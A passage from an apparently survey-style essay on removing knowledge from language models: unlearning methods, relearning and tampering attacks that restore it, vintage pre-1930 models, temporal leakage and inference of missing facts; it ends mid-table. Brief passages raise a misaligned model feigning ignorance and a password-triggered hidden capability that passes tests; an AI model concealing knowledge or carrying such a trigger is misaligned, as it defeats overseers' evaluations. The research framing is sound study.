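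In one comparison, RMU cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 30.5%, not far above chance, while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by only one point. However, the model's writing about the removed subject became close to gibberish. The perplexity of this writing, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a separate model, rose from 6.0 to 24.8.

### Teaching a model to write like a novice

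The comparison comes from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), aims for a model that is both ignorant and fluent. It uses the model's own sense of what an expert would write. The researchers run each text through the original model twice, once with an introduction attributing it to a specialist in bioweapons and once with an introduction attributing it to a novice. They then calculate new target probabilities:

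*P*′(*X*) ∝ *P*(*X*) × (*P*(*X* | novice) / *P*(*X* | expert))^*η*

*P*(*X*) is the probability that the original model gives to the text *X*, and *η* sets the strength of the change. Suppose the next word could be the name of an enzyme and, according to the model, an expert is four times as likely as a novice to write it. If *η* is 1, the enzyme's probability falls to a quarter of its original value, and words that experts and novices are equally likely to write keep theirs. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

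The researchers then train a small set of extra weights in the early layers to reproduce the new probabilities on the forget set and the old ones on the retain set. Smaller models also need a third loss to keep their writing fluent. In a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 82.7% to 32.7%, and the general knowledge score fell from 80.8% to 78.8%. When a smaller model treated with ELM was asked about two families of viruses, its output included "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant."

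ELM also did better than earlier methods on Harry Potter. The original Llama model answered 66.4% of multiple-choice questions about the books correctly, compared with 58.6% for Eldan and Russinovich's version and 38.3% for the ELM version. Gandikota and colleagues found almost none of the removed biology knowledge in the ELM model's activations, and a 5,000-step automated search failed to find a string of characters that would make it explain how to strengthen a flu virus. These results are much stronger than those from 2023, but they come from testing what the model writes and computes when asked about the subject, while a relearning test examines its weights.

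### What relearning brings back

Deeb and Roger applied their split-facts test to RMU, reversed loss and fine-tuning on wrong answers. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and sets of 785 questions on topics such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, it recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. This held even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's performance on other questions.

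The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy on these. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts like these because researchers can be sure that the model learned them from one source. Those tests therefore probably make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

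Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on a similar model. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning the weights or altering the activations. For four of the methods, the table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio and a score for the model's conversation quality after unlearning.

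| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. The one method in the table that resisted fine-tuning had left the model barely able to write fluently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* later found the same false robustness.

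Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted the fine-tuning steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the highest learning rate they tried, the untreated model, which started at 48%, needed 10 steps, while a model treated with ELM needed 20 and one treated with RMU needed 23. A different model, which O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strongly filtered data, needed 126. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ, but the gap is large and agrees with the results of O'Brien and colleagues and of the tests of GRAM.

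Newer methods have improved on this but still don't fully prevent relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 26% after a standard unlearning method, and 60 samples from the forget set brought it back to 63%. A version hardened against relearning reached only 36%. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that suppressed invented facts almost perfectly, as judged by a language model, and far better than most rivals. One pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts still weakened the suppression.

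Retraining can restore removed knowledge even when the training data doesn't cover it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on a few samples about biology restored what they had lost about cybersecurity, and the reverse. Biology samples don't teach cybersecurity, so the retraining must have switched off something that was suppressing both. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore either subject in that study, but *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that harmless retraining restored the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models. The two studies used different methods and facts, so unrelated training may restore knowledge in some unlearned models and not in others.

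*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why removed knowledge can return. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Existing methods mostly change activations along the few dominant directions, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes along the minor directions last longer, and a method that concentrated on them let less knowledge return.

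### How a relearning test can mislead

A developer who runs a relearning test with only one setting could easily conclude that the knowledge is gone when it isn't. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the test's settings and found that small learning rates recovered nothing from any model, while large ones destroyed the models. One common training algorithm also recovered nothing, and another ruined every model. The most effective attack mixed texts from the forget set and the retain set.

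Rosati and colleagues deliberately made a model harder to fine-tune. In some of its weight matrices, they multiplied a few of the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input), for example by 10,000, then added layers that shrink the result back. The model's outputs stay practically the same, but its error now changes so steeply with the weights that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model within about ten steps. When they applied this to a model treated with ELM, fine-tuning didn't restore its biology knowledge at any learning rate they tried. The method itself doesn't delete any knowledge, and they proved that an attacker who understands it can undo it by splitting the altered layers into several gentler ones, which makes the model bigger.

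A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* worried that if somebody found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, a model could appear to have forgotten a subject on every test but recall it when a prompt contained a secret password. The split-facts test would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone. The commenter thought the test was usable because good resistance to fine-tuning was hopeless against an attacker with full access to the weights.

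### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfectly suppressing a model's knowledge in its outputs would be enough to remove it. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, which is the best result any method based on outputs could achieve. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle.

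They also trained a network with random weights to copy the oracle. It behaved the same way but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already handle Korean, so it can match the oracle through small changes that leave most of that ability in place. A random network has no Korean to begin with, and copying the oracle doesn't teach it any.

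Developers don't have an oracle, since training one would mean filtering the data and starting again. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a randomly initialized network to copy the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new network sees Korean text during this training, but it learns only to copy the suppressed model's useless predictions about it. It resisted relearning far better than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The researchers got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract.

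The drawback is that distillation into a random network means training a whole new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(suppressed) + *αβN*

*N* is random noise and *β* sets its size. When *α* is 0, the model is undamaged, and when *α* and *β* are both 1, it is a completely random network. They then trained the damaged model to copy the suppressed one until it had recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retain set. More damage made the model harder to retrain on Korean but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering needs labels for all of it.

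That saves a modest share of a very large cost. But many developers already distil their big models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and if they do the unlearning first, they get the extra robustness at almost no additional cost.

The evidence is weaker for realistic subjects. Lee and colleagues tried the method on a Google model with 2 billion parameters and the WMDP questions, with *α* at 0.25. It made unlearning more durable but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. They think this is mainly because they repaired the model with far too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original pretraining data, but they did not test the method with enough text to find out.

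Distillation can't fix a poorly suppressed model, because the new network copies its predictions, including any knowledge that shows in them. This makes knowledge of microphones hard to remove. If the suppressed model avoids the word "microphone" but still expects a listener in a van to hear every word through a device hidden under a table, the new network will learn to expect it too.

### When suppression is enough

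Most people who use a leading model can only send it prompts, and suppression works fairly well against prompt attacks. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the best of five prompt attacks raised the RMU model's accuracy by 8 points and the rerouted model's by 2, while tampering raised them by 31 and 40. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that dangerous information is hard enough to reach. McKinney and colleagues found that when customers' fine-tuning weakened the effect of the group's unlearning method, the company that owned the model could often restore it by adding the same change to the weights again, without recalculating it.

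This defence depends on the company keeping the weights private, because anyone who downloads or steals them can retrain the model as easily as the company can. A model that resists five prompt attacks might also fail against others. Deeb and Roger point to earlier work in which handwritten prompts got dangerous information out of an RMU model that had resisted many automated attacks. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack, so they suggest that evaluators use it as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

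### A model that still has the knowledge

The microphone proposal requires making the knowledge unavailable to the model itself, not to outsiders. The forget loss applies only to the texts in the forget set, such as pages from microphone manuals. A plan in which a thief wears soft shoes doesn't look like those pages, so the training doesn't discourage the model from using what it knows about eavesdropping to choose between plans, as long as it doesn't write about microphones.

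The main question is therefore how far suppression spreads beyond the forget set, and the evidence is mixed. The Harry Potter model stopped writing about Hogwarts but could still answer trivia questions, so suppression didn't carry over from one kind of task to another. With ELM and RMU, the researchers couldn't find the answers to biology questions in the activations, which suggests that the model can't easily use that knowledge when thinking about biology. None of these experiments tested whether a suppressed model still uses the knowledge while working on something else, such as guarding a vault.

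A misaligned model might also pretend not to know something. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that the split-facts test should be fairly hard to fool this way, because the test trains the model to give correct answers and so doesn't rely on its cooperation. That is a good reason to prefer it to simply asking the model questions, but Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover general skills such as writing code.

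A more immediate problem is that the vault scheme trains the model on microphone recordings. If the model's knowledge of microphones is only suppressed, this training is a relearning attack by its own developer. Training on a few samples from biology papers brought back knowledge of hacking, so training on a few recordings of footsteps could plausibly bring back wiretaps, hidden bugs and everything else the model had read about eavesdropping. A model that never had the knowledge would learn only what the recordings contain.

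## What happens when a model is trained on a world without a technology?

A developer who wants training text that never mentions a technology could use text written before it existed. Vintage models are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. The training text for one of them, talkie, stops at the end of 1930, so it doesn't mention digital computers, programmers or spam email. Developers of vintage models don't have to filter out passing mentions of later technologies, so these models are the closest existing test of removing a whole category of knowledge.

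Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are a rough test of this technique, partly because nobody built them for alignment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain that they want to learn how far models can generalise beyond their training data and how well they can predict the future. A cutoff date also removes far more than one technology. Talkie lacks knowledge of computers, jet engines, nuclear weapons and the Second World War, so when it fails at a task, nobody can be sure which gap caused the failure.

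The language model Talkie was trained on a world that had microphones, since its name is old slang for films with sound. A model trained on a world without the telephone would need a cutoff in the 1870s. One such model, TimeCapsuleLLM, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, the year before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked it about 394 events from before its cutoff, and it got none fully right. A model with so little knowledge of its own period can't show much about how ignorance of one device affects a capable AI.

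### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used only text from before 1931 because works that old are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

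On average, the twin did better on standard tests. The two models were similar on core language understanding and numeracy, and the gap was clearest on tests of knowledge. Many of those questions concern things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, because a well-read person of 1930 could in principle have answered the remaining questions.

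Poor scans are one possible cause. Every text in talkie's training data started on paper, and text-recognition software does badly on old pages. In *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, it turned the Emerald City into the "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such output reached 30% of the performance of models trained on the same texts typed out by people, with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software is more accurate, but it tended to insert modern facts into the old text, so the researchers are building their own.

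This means the comparison with the twin can't show how much of the shortfall comes from not knowing the modern world, rather than from bad scans or the subjects that old books happen to cover. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff.

Some apparent gaps in knowledge also come from a test's unfamiliar wording. Luo and colleagues took a common-sense test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and kept only scenes that don't depend on modern life, such as cooking or fishing. They then had a language model rewrite 2,048 of these in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewriting lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%. It raised the score of their own vintage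 model from 36.2% to 40.0% and hardly changed talkie's.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote a test whose answers come from texts published between 1831 and 1930. They checked which of several answers each model rated most probable. Talkie scored 44.0% on questions of knowledge and inference and 39.5% on filling gaps in period texts, while its twin scored 34.1% and 18.2%. The twin's advantage in knowledge is limited to the modern world. When the models had to write their own answers, vintage models couldn't compete with commercial ones.

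In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of dated web text and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version scored 72.2% on the original common-sense test, against 76.0% for a Google model of similar size with no date limit. On easy school science, it scored 54.4% against 81.8%. A 2024 cutoff excludes almost no school science, so that gap must come from the data or the training method. Yearly versions might still be useful for studying excision. Two neighbouring versions differ by one year of text rather than a century, so a technology that appeared in that year would be a much larger part of the difference between them.

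A model larger than talkie might be more informative. In April, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 (2020) and hoped to release it in the summer. They thought they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. In September 2026, their page still described the larger model as a plan, and Yakura and colleagues counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind.

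### Python for a model that has never seen a computer

Levine and colleagues tested vintage models and modern twins of several sizes on programming in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. Each problem came with a few other Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one program was correct.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which had trained on plenty of code from the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the decoder. talkie copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

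That is a change of one character, and with 100 attempts some successes might be luck. Levine and colleagues think the result suggests that the model understands inverse functions, which is plausible. Modular arithmetic and ciphers are much older than computers, so the model had presumably learned the idea from its training text, and the prompt supplied the notation.

The microphone proposal roughly requires a model to use a description of an unfamiliar technology. The Python result suggests that a model of this size can do so, but only to a small extent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which would be far harder.

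### Answers in the words of the period

Developers usually post-train a model on examples that people or other models have written recently. For a vintage model, those examples introduce the knowledge and habits that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

To avoid this, Levine and colleagues made talkie's first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers and trained talkie to score higher. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. Levine and colleagues accept that this inevitably gives talkie some modern behaviour. After the process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites.

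Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM, which they released in June 2026. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Every example answer had to come from a passage in a period source. A program rejected any answer containing a number or word that wasn't in the passage, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". For example, an answer drawn from a passage about bees couldn't use the word "ecosystem" unless the passage did.

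Luo and colleagues made 1,000 such examples and checked them by hand. A modern model wrote the questions for this set, but they then trained TypewriterLM to write questions and used it to produce 287,860 more pairs. Versions of TypewriterLM trained on the small and large sets won 46.5% and 42.0% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a vintage model whose developer used answers that a modern model wrote freely. TypewriterLM is more than twice as big as GPT-1900, so the rule may have hurt its performance.

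The rule controls the vocabulary of the answers better than the preferences used to select them. A modern model still ranked the candidate answers and chose which to keep, so it could have favored answers that suit a modern reader, even though all their words are from before 1913.

### Measuring surprise

To check that a vintage model really is ignorant of later events, researchers measure how improbable it finds descriptions of them. The usual unit is bits per byte:

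bits per byte = *L* / (ln 2 × *n*)

*L* is the model's total loss on the text, the sum of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits. *n* is the length of the text in bytes, and in plain English text each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

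The sentence "The war is over." is 16 bytes long. Suppose a model splits it into five tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/32, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/4. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, because 2³ = 8, so the five tokens take 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 16 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If the model had given "over" a probability of 1/256, that token would have taken 8 bits instead of 4, and the score would have been 20/16, or 1.25 bits per byte.

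Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at almost 5,000 short event descriptions from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues built a similar test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. They scored each description together with its year.

They also tested recall by asking each model whether it knew of an event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. They used the 1,744 events that a modern Google model could identify and date correctly, and had the same Google model mark the answers. The strict mark required the right year and a true fact not already in the question, while the relaxed mark required only the fact. The table gives results for the versions trained to answer questions and uses the relaxed mark for recall.

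| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Bits per byte, before cutoff | Bits per byte, after cutoff | Recall, before cutoff | Recall, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
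| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Surprise was higher for later events in all five models, while in a modern model it stayed roughly level across the three centuries. For talkie, the surprise of a 60-byte description averaged about 79 bits if the event came before the cutoff and 112 bits if it came after. A 33-bit difference makes a text about nine billion times less probable.

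The surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoffs, so the boundary is blurred on the early side too. TypewriterLM's training text is concentrated between 1800 and 1900, and a vintage model may have less knowledge of the years just before its cutoff than the date suggests. When a user asked talkie to describe 2026, it predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days.

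talkie also seems unaware of where its knowledge stops. Duvenaud, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, wrote that such models weren't yet smart enough, as far as the team could tell, to work out their own cutoff date. An AI that couldn't notice its own gap would suit the microphone proposal, but Duvenaud's explanation was the models' limited ability, which a more capable AI wouldn't share.

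### What gets past a date filter

A model's average surprise at later text can hide a few leaks. If one document from after the cutoff gets into the training data, the model may learn a fact from it and still be surprised by almost everything else. Researchers call this temporal leakage, and it has happened even to carefully built vintage models.

When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws from the New Deal, the programme he began in 1933. Levine and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using a classifier to remove documents containing short word sequences that didn't belong to the period. The 7-billion-parameter version had clearly still learned about the New Deal, and the larger version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

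Yet when someone asked talkie directly whether a second world war was coming, it answered that this was unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A tester who asked only that question would have wrongly concluded that the filter had worked. A model can evidently have some later knowledge without using it in every relevant answer, so a few direct questions are also a poor way to check whether knowledge has been removed.

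Newer text can get into a collection of old books. A publisher may reissue a book from 1925 with a preface from 1960, an editor may add footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from TypewriterLM's training text. TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text was filtered less strictly, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

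They traced two of their own leaks to the catalogue dates that the filter relied on. For a journal or an official series, that date can be the year the series began. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789. They couldn't trace a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

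The recall test gives a rough idea of how common such leaks are. In it, talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of later events, about nine of 1,025. But it recalled only 53.3% of earlier events, so it presumably also failed to recall many later events it had read about. If it recalled both kinds equally well, roughly 1.7% of later events would have left usable information in its training data. The real share could be higher, because leaked events appear in far fewer documents than famous old ones, or lower, because the relaxed marking can count a lucky guess as correct. Before conversational training, talkie recalled just 8.8% of earlier events and 0.3% of later ones, so testing that earlier version would have missed most of what it knew.

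A leak of that size might not matter for virology, because someone designing a pathogen needs many facts and a model that has kept one or two in a hundred is little help. But the existence of microphones is a single fact, and one stray document could reveal it. Filtering by publication date is also much simpler than filtering by subject, because most documents have a date and the 1930 cutoff is clear. A developer trying to filter out microphones would have to decide which documents count.

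Leaked attitudes are harder to find than leaked events. Luo and colleagues point out that their test can't detect social values from after 1913, because finding those would require someone to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them.

Ordinary models can also contain information from after their official cutoffs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt suggested a November cutoff, the model described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that nobody had announced until 8 November.

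### Telling a modern model to forget

Training a vintage model takes a lot of work. It is much easier to tell a modern model to answer as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date. Economists and forecasters would like this to work because they could then test a model's predictions on past events.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three modern models could follow an instruction to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who was president in a given year, but only about 19.2% of the time when the later knowledge mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020. The pandemic delayed them to 2021, and a model can give that date even when nobody has mentioned the pandemic.

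Better prompts help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on a stricter version of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step cut its success rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later events.

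These tests check whether an answer changes, but forecasts can reveal smaller traces of knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use nothing from after January 2023. Each model's training data extended past the outcomes of some questions and ended before the outcomes of the rest. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

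Each forecast's score is the square of its distance from the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose outcomes they had read about. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%, probably because elections get so much coverage.

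One comparison makes it unlikely that the second group of questions was simply harder. Li and colleagues took questions from the last three months of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions about events that could not have been in either model's training data.

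The most useful result for excision is that almost all of the models' written reasoning avoided referring to anything after the pretended cutoff, yet their forecasts still showed leaked knowledge. Models trained specifically to reason had slightly cleaner reasoning than the others (98.8% against 98.2%), but their forecasts showed more leakage. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* had found reasoning models better at the indirect questions, but it only checked whether the final answer switched. A model can switch its answer while the rest of what it knows still shapes its probabilities.

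The unlearning experiments left open whether a model uses suppressed knowledge in work that doesn't mention it. These results are some evidence that models do, at least when only a prompt suppresses the knowledge.

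## Can a model work out or look up what it was never taught?

Even if a developer removed every mention of microphones from the training text, the model could still learn about them. It might piece the idea together from hints in the remaining text, or invent the device from what it knows about physics. It could also read about microphones after training, in a prompt or on the web.

### An unnamed city

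Traces of a censored dangerous fact can remain in other documents, such as descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can piece such traces together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between known cities and an unknown place with a label such as "City 50337". One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. None of the statements said that City 50337 was Paris.

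A single distance narrows down a city's location only a little. The places 16,900 km from Sydney form a large circle centred in the Atlantic, which passes close to both Paris and London. Adding a distance from Cape Town would leave at most two points, and a third distance would show which is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't guess the location from a nearby city, and they added noise to the distances.

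After training, the researchers asked the model which city the label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Across five hidden cities, it was right 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked what people eat in the city, it gave the correct dish a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, so the inference probably happened during training.

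The task was easier than discovering a microphone because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. A model with no knowledge of microphones has nothing to attach a label to, and no label to show that something is missing. Another task in the same study removed the labels. Each training example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two hidden functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*, without naming a function or indicating that there were two. GPT-3.5 usually failed to identify the pair, but did better than the baseline.

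Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, because those situations would be much more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared them on, and they thought the ability might improve with scale. Later work described in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models could infer what behaviour their fine-tuning was teaching them.

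Models have also improved at combining facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models couldn't silently combine two facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could combine one such fact with one from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 that newer models could silently combine two or three facts.

Text with every mention of microphones removed would still contain many hints about them. For example, a minister resigns over a remark made in a private room, or an orchestra in Vienna earns money from listeners in Japan who have never seen it play. Each story has other explanations, such as an informer or a generous patron, but thousands of them are much harder to explain unless people can record sound or send it a long way. A model might infer this from the stories together even if no single document states it, just as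 no single distance was enough to identify Paris. No experiment has tested whether a model can do this for a technology missing from its training data.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Sometimes the remaining knowledge strictly implies what the developer removed. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a stricter goal than forgetting a single fact. Let *K* be everything the model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removes, and *R* a set of rules of inference. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* only if

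*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

where Ω is everything that anyone could deduce from the remaining facts using those rules. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate the problem with the Harry Potter books. A model may no longer recall that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but it can work this out if it still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

Remaining facts can also make a lost one likely without proving it. In one example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model seemed to have lost the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. It retained the fact that neighbouring Bernardsville is in that county, which makes the lost fact a good guess.

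Unlearned models reveal removed facts when a question requires several steps. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, describe a model that can't say what nationality Tom Cruise has but can name the continent his country is in. They wrote six kinds of multi-step question and measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost on them. With one common unlearning method, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions, but only 27% on questions that required it to reason backwards from a false consequence. With reversed loss, the same model lost 89% on the backward questions but only 33% on questions answerable by ruling out alternatives. A developer who tested only direct questions, or only one kind of indirect question, could therefore miss the leak.

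The obvious response is to remove the supporting facts as well. Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in two models of about 30 billion parameters. They searched each model for chains of facts that implied a target, then compared removing only the targets, removing every supporting fact they had found, and removing just enough supporting facts to break every chain, starting with those the model was less sure of. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 with reversed loss, on scales where higher is better. "Chains weakened" measures how unusable the supporting chains became, and "nearby facts" is the share of answers about related facts that stayed the same.

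| Facts removed | Chains weakened | Nearby facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and cheapest set | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing everything destroyed Gemma's reasoning along with its knowledge of the books. Qwen3.5 did better, keeping 71% of its answers about nearby facts and almost all its reasoning ability. But finding the chains is difficult even for family relationships in one set of novels. The search found 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, while a graph built from the books yielded 2,794. The method also became less effective as more facts were removed. The average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

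### Inventing what is missing

If no chain of known facts leads to the answer, a model might still invent it. In *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), Robert Yang proposed using excision to study this. Developers would remove a theorem or algorithm together with everything that entails it, then test whether the model could derive it again from basic principles. One of Yang's suggested targets was the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, a fast way to search for a word in a long text.

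Michael Hla tried something similar with physics, using a vintage model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla showed it the experimental results that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, but considered it too small for real reasoning. A failure at that size would therefore be weak evidence about what a larger model could do.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a test close to Yang's on modern models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each of 20 algorithms, they made the model unlearn it, then gave the model programming problems that it could not solve fast enough any other way. The model could run code, submit solutions and get feedback on its failures from a copy of itself. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm without hints, 128 with a general hint, and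 128 with a step-by-step explanation in plain language. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for the largest model, Gemma-4-12B.

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
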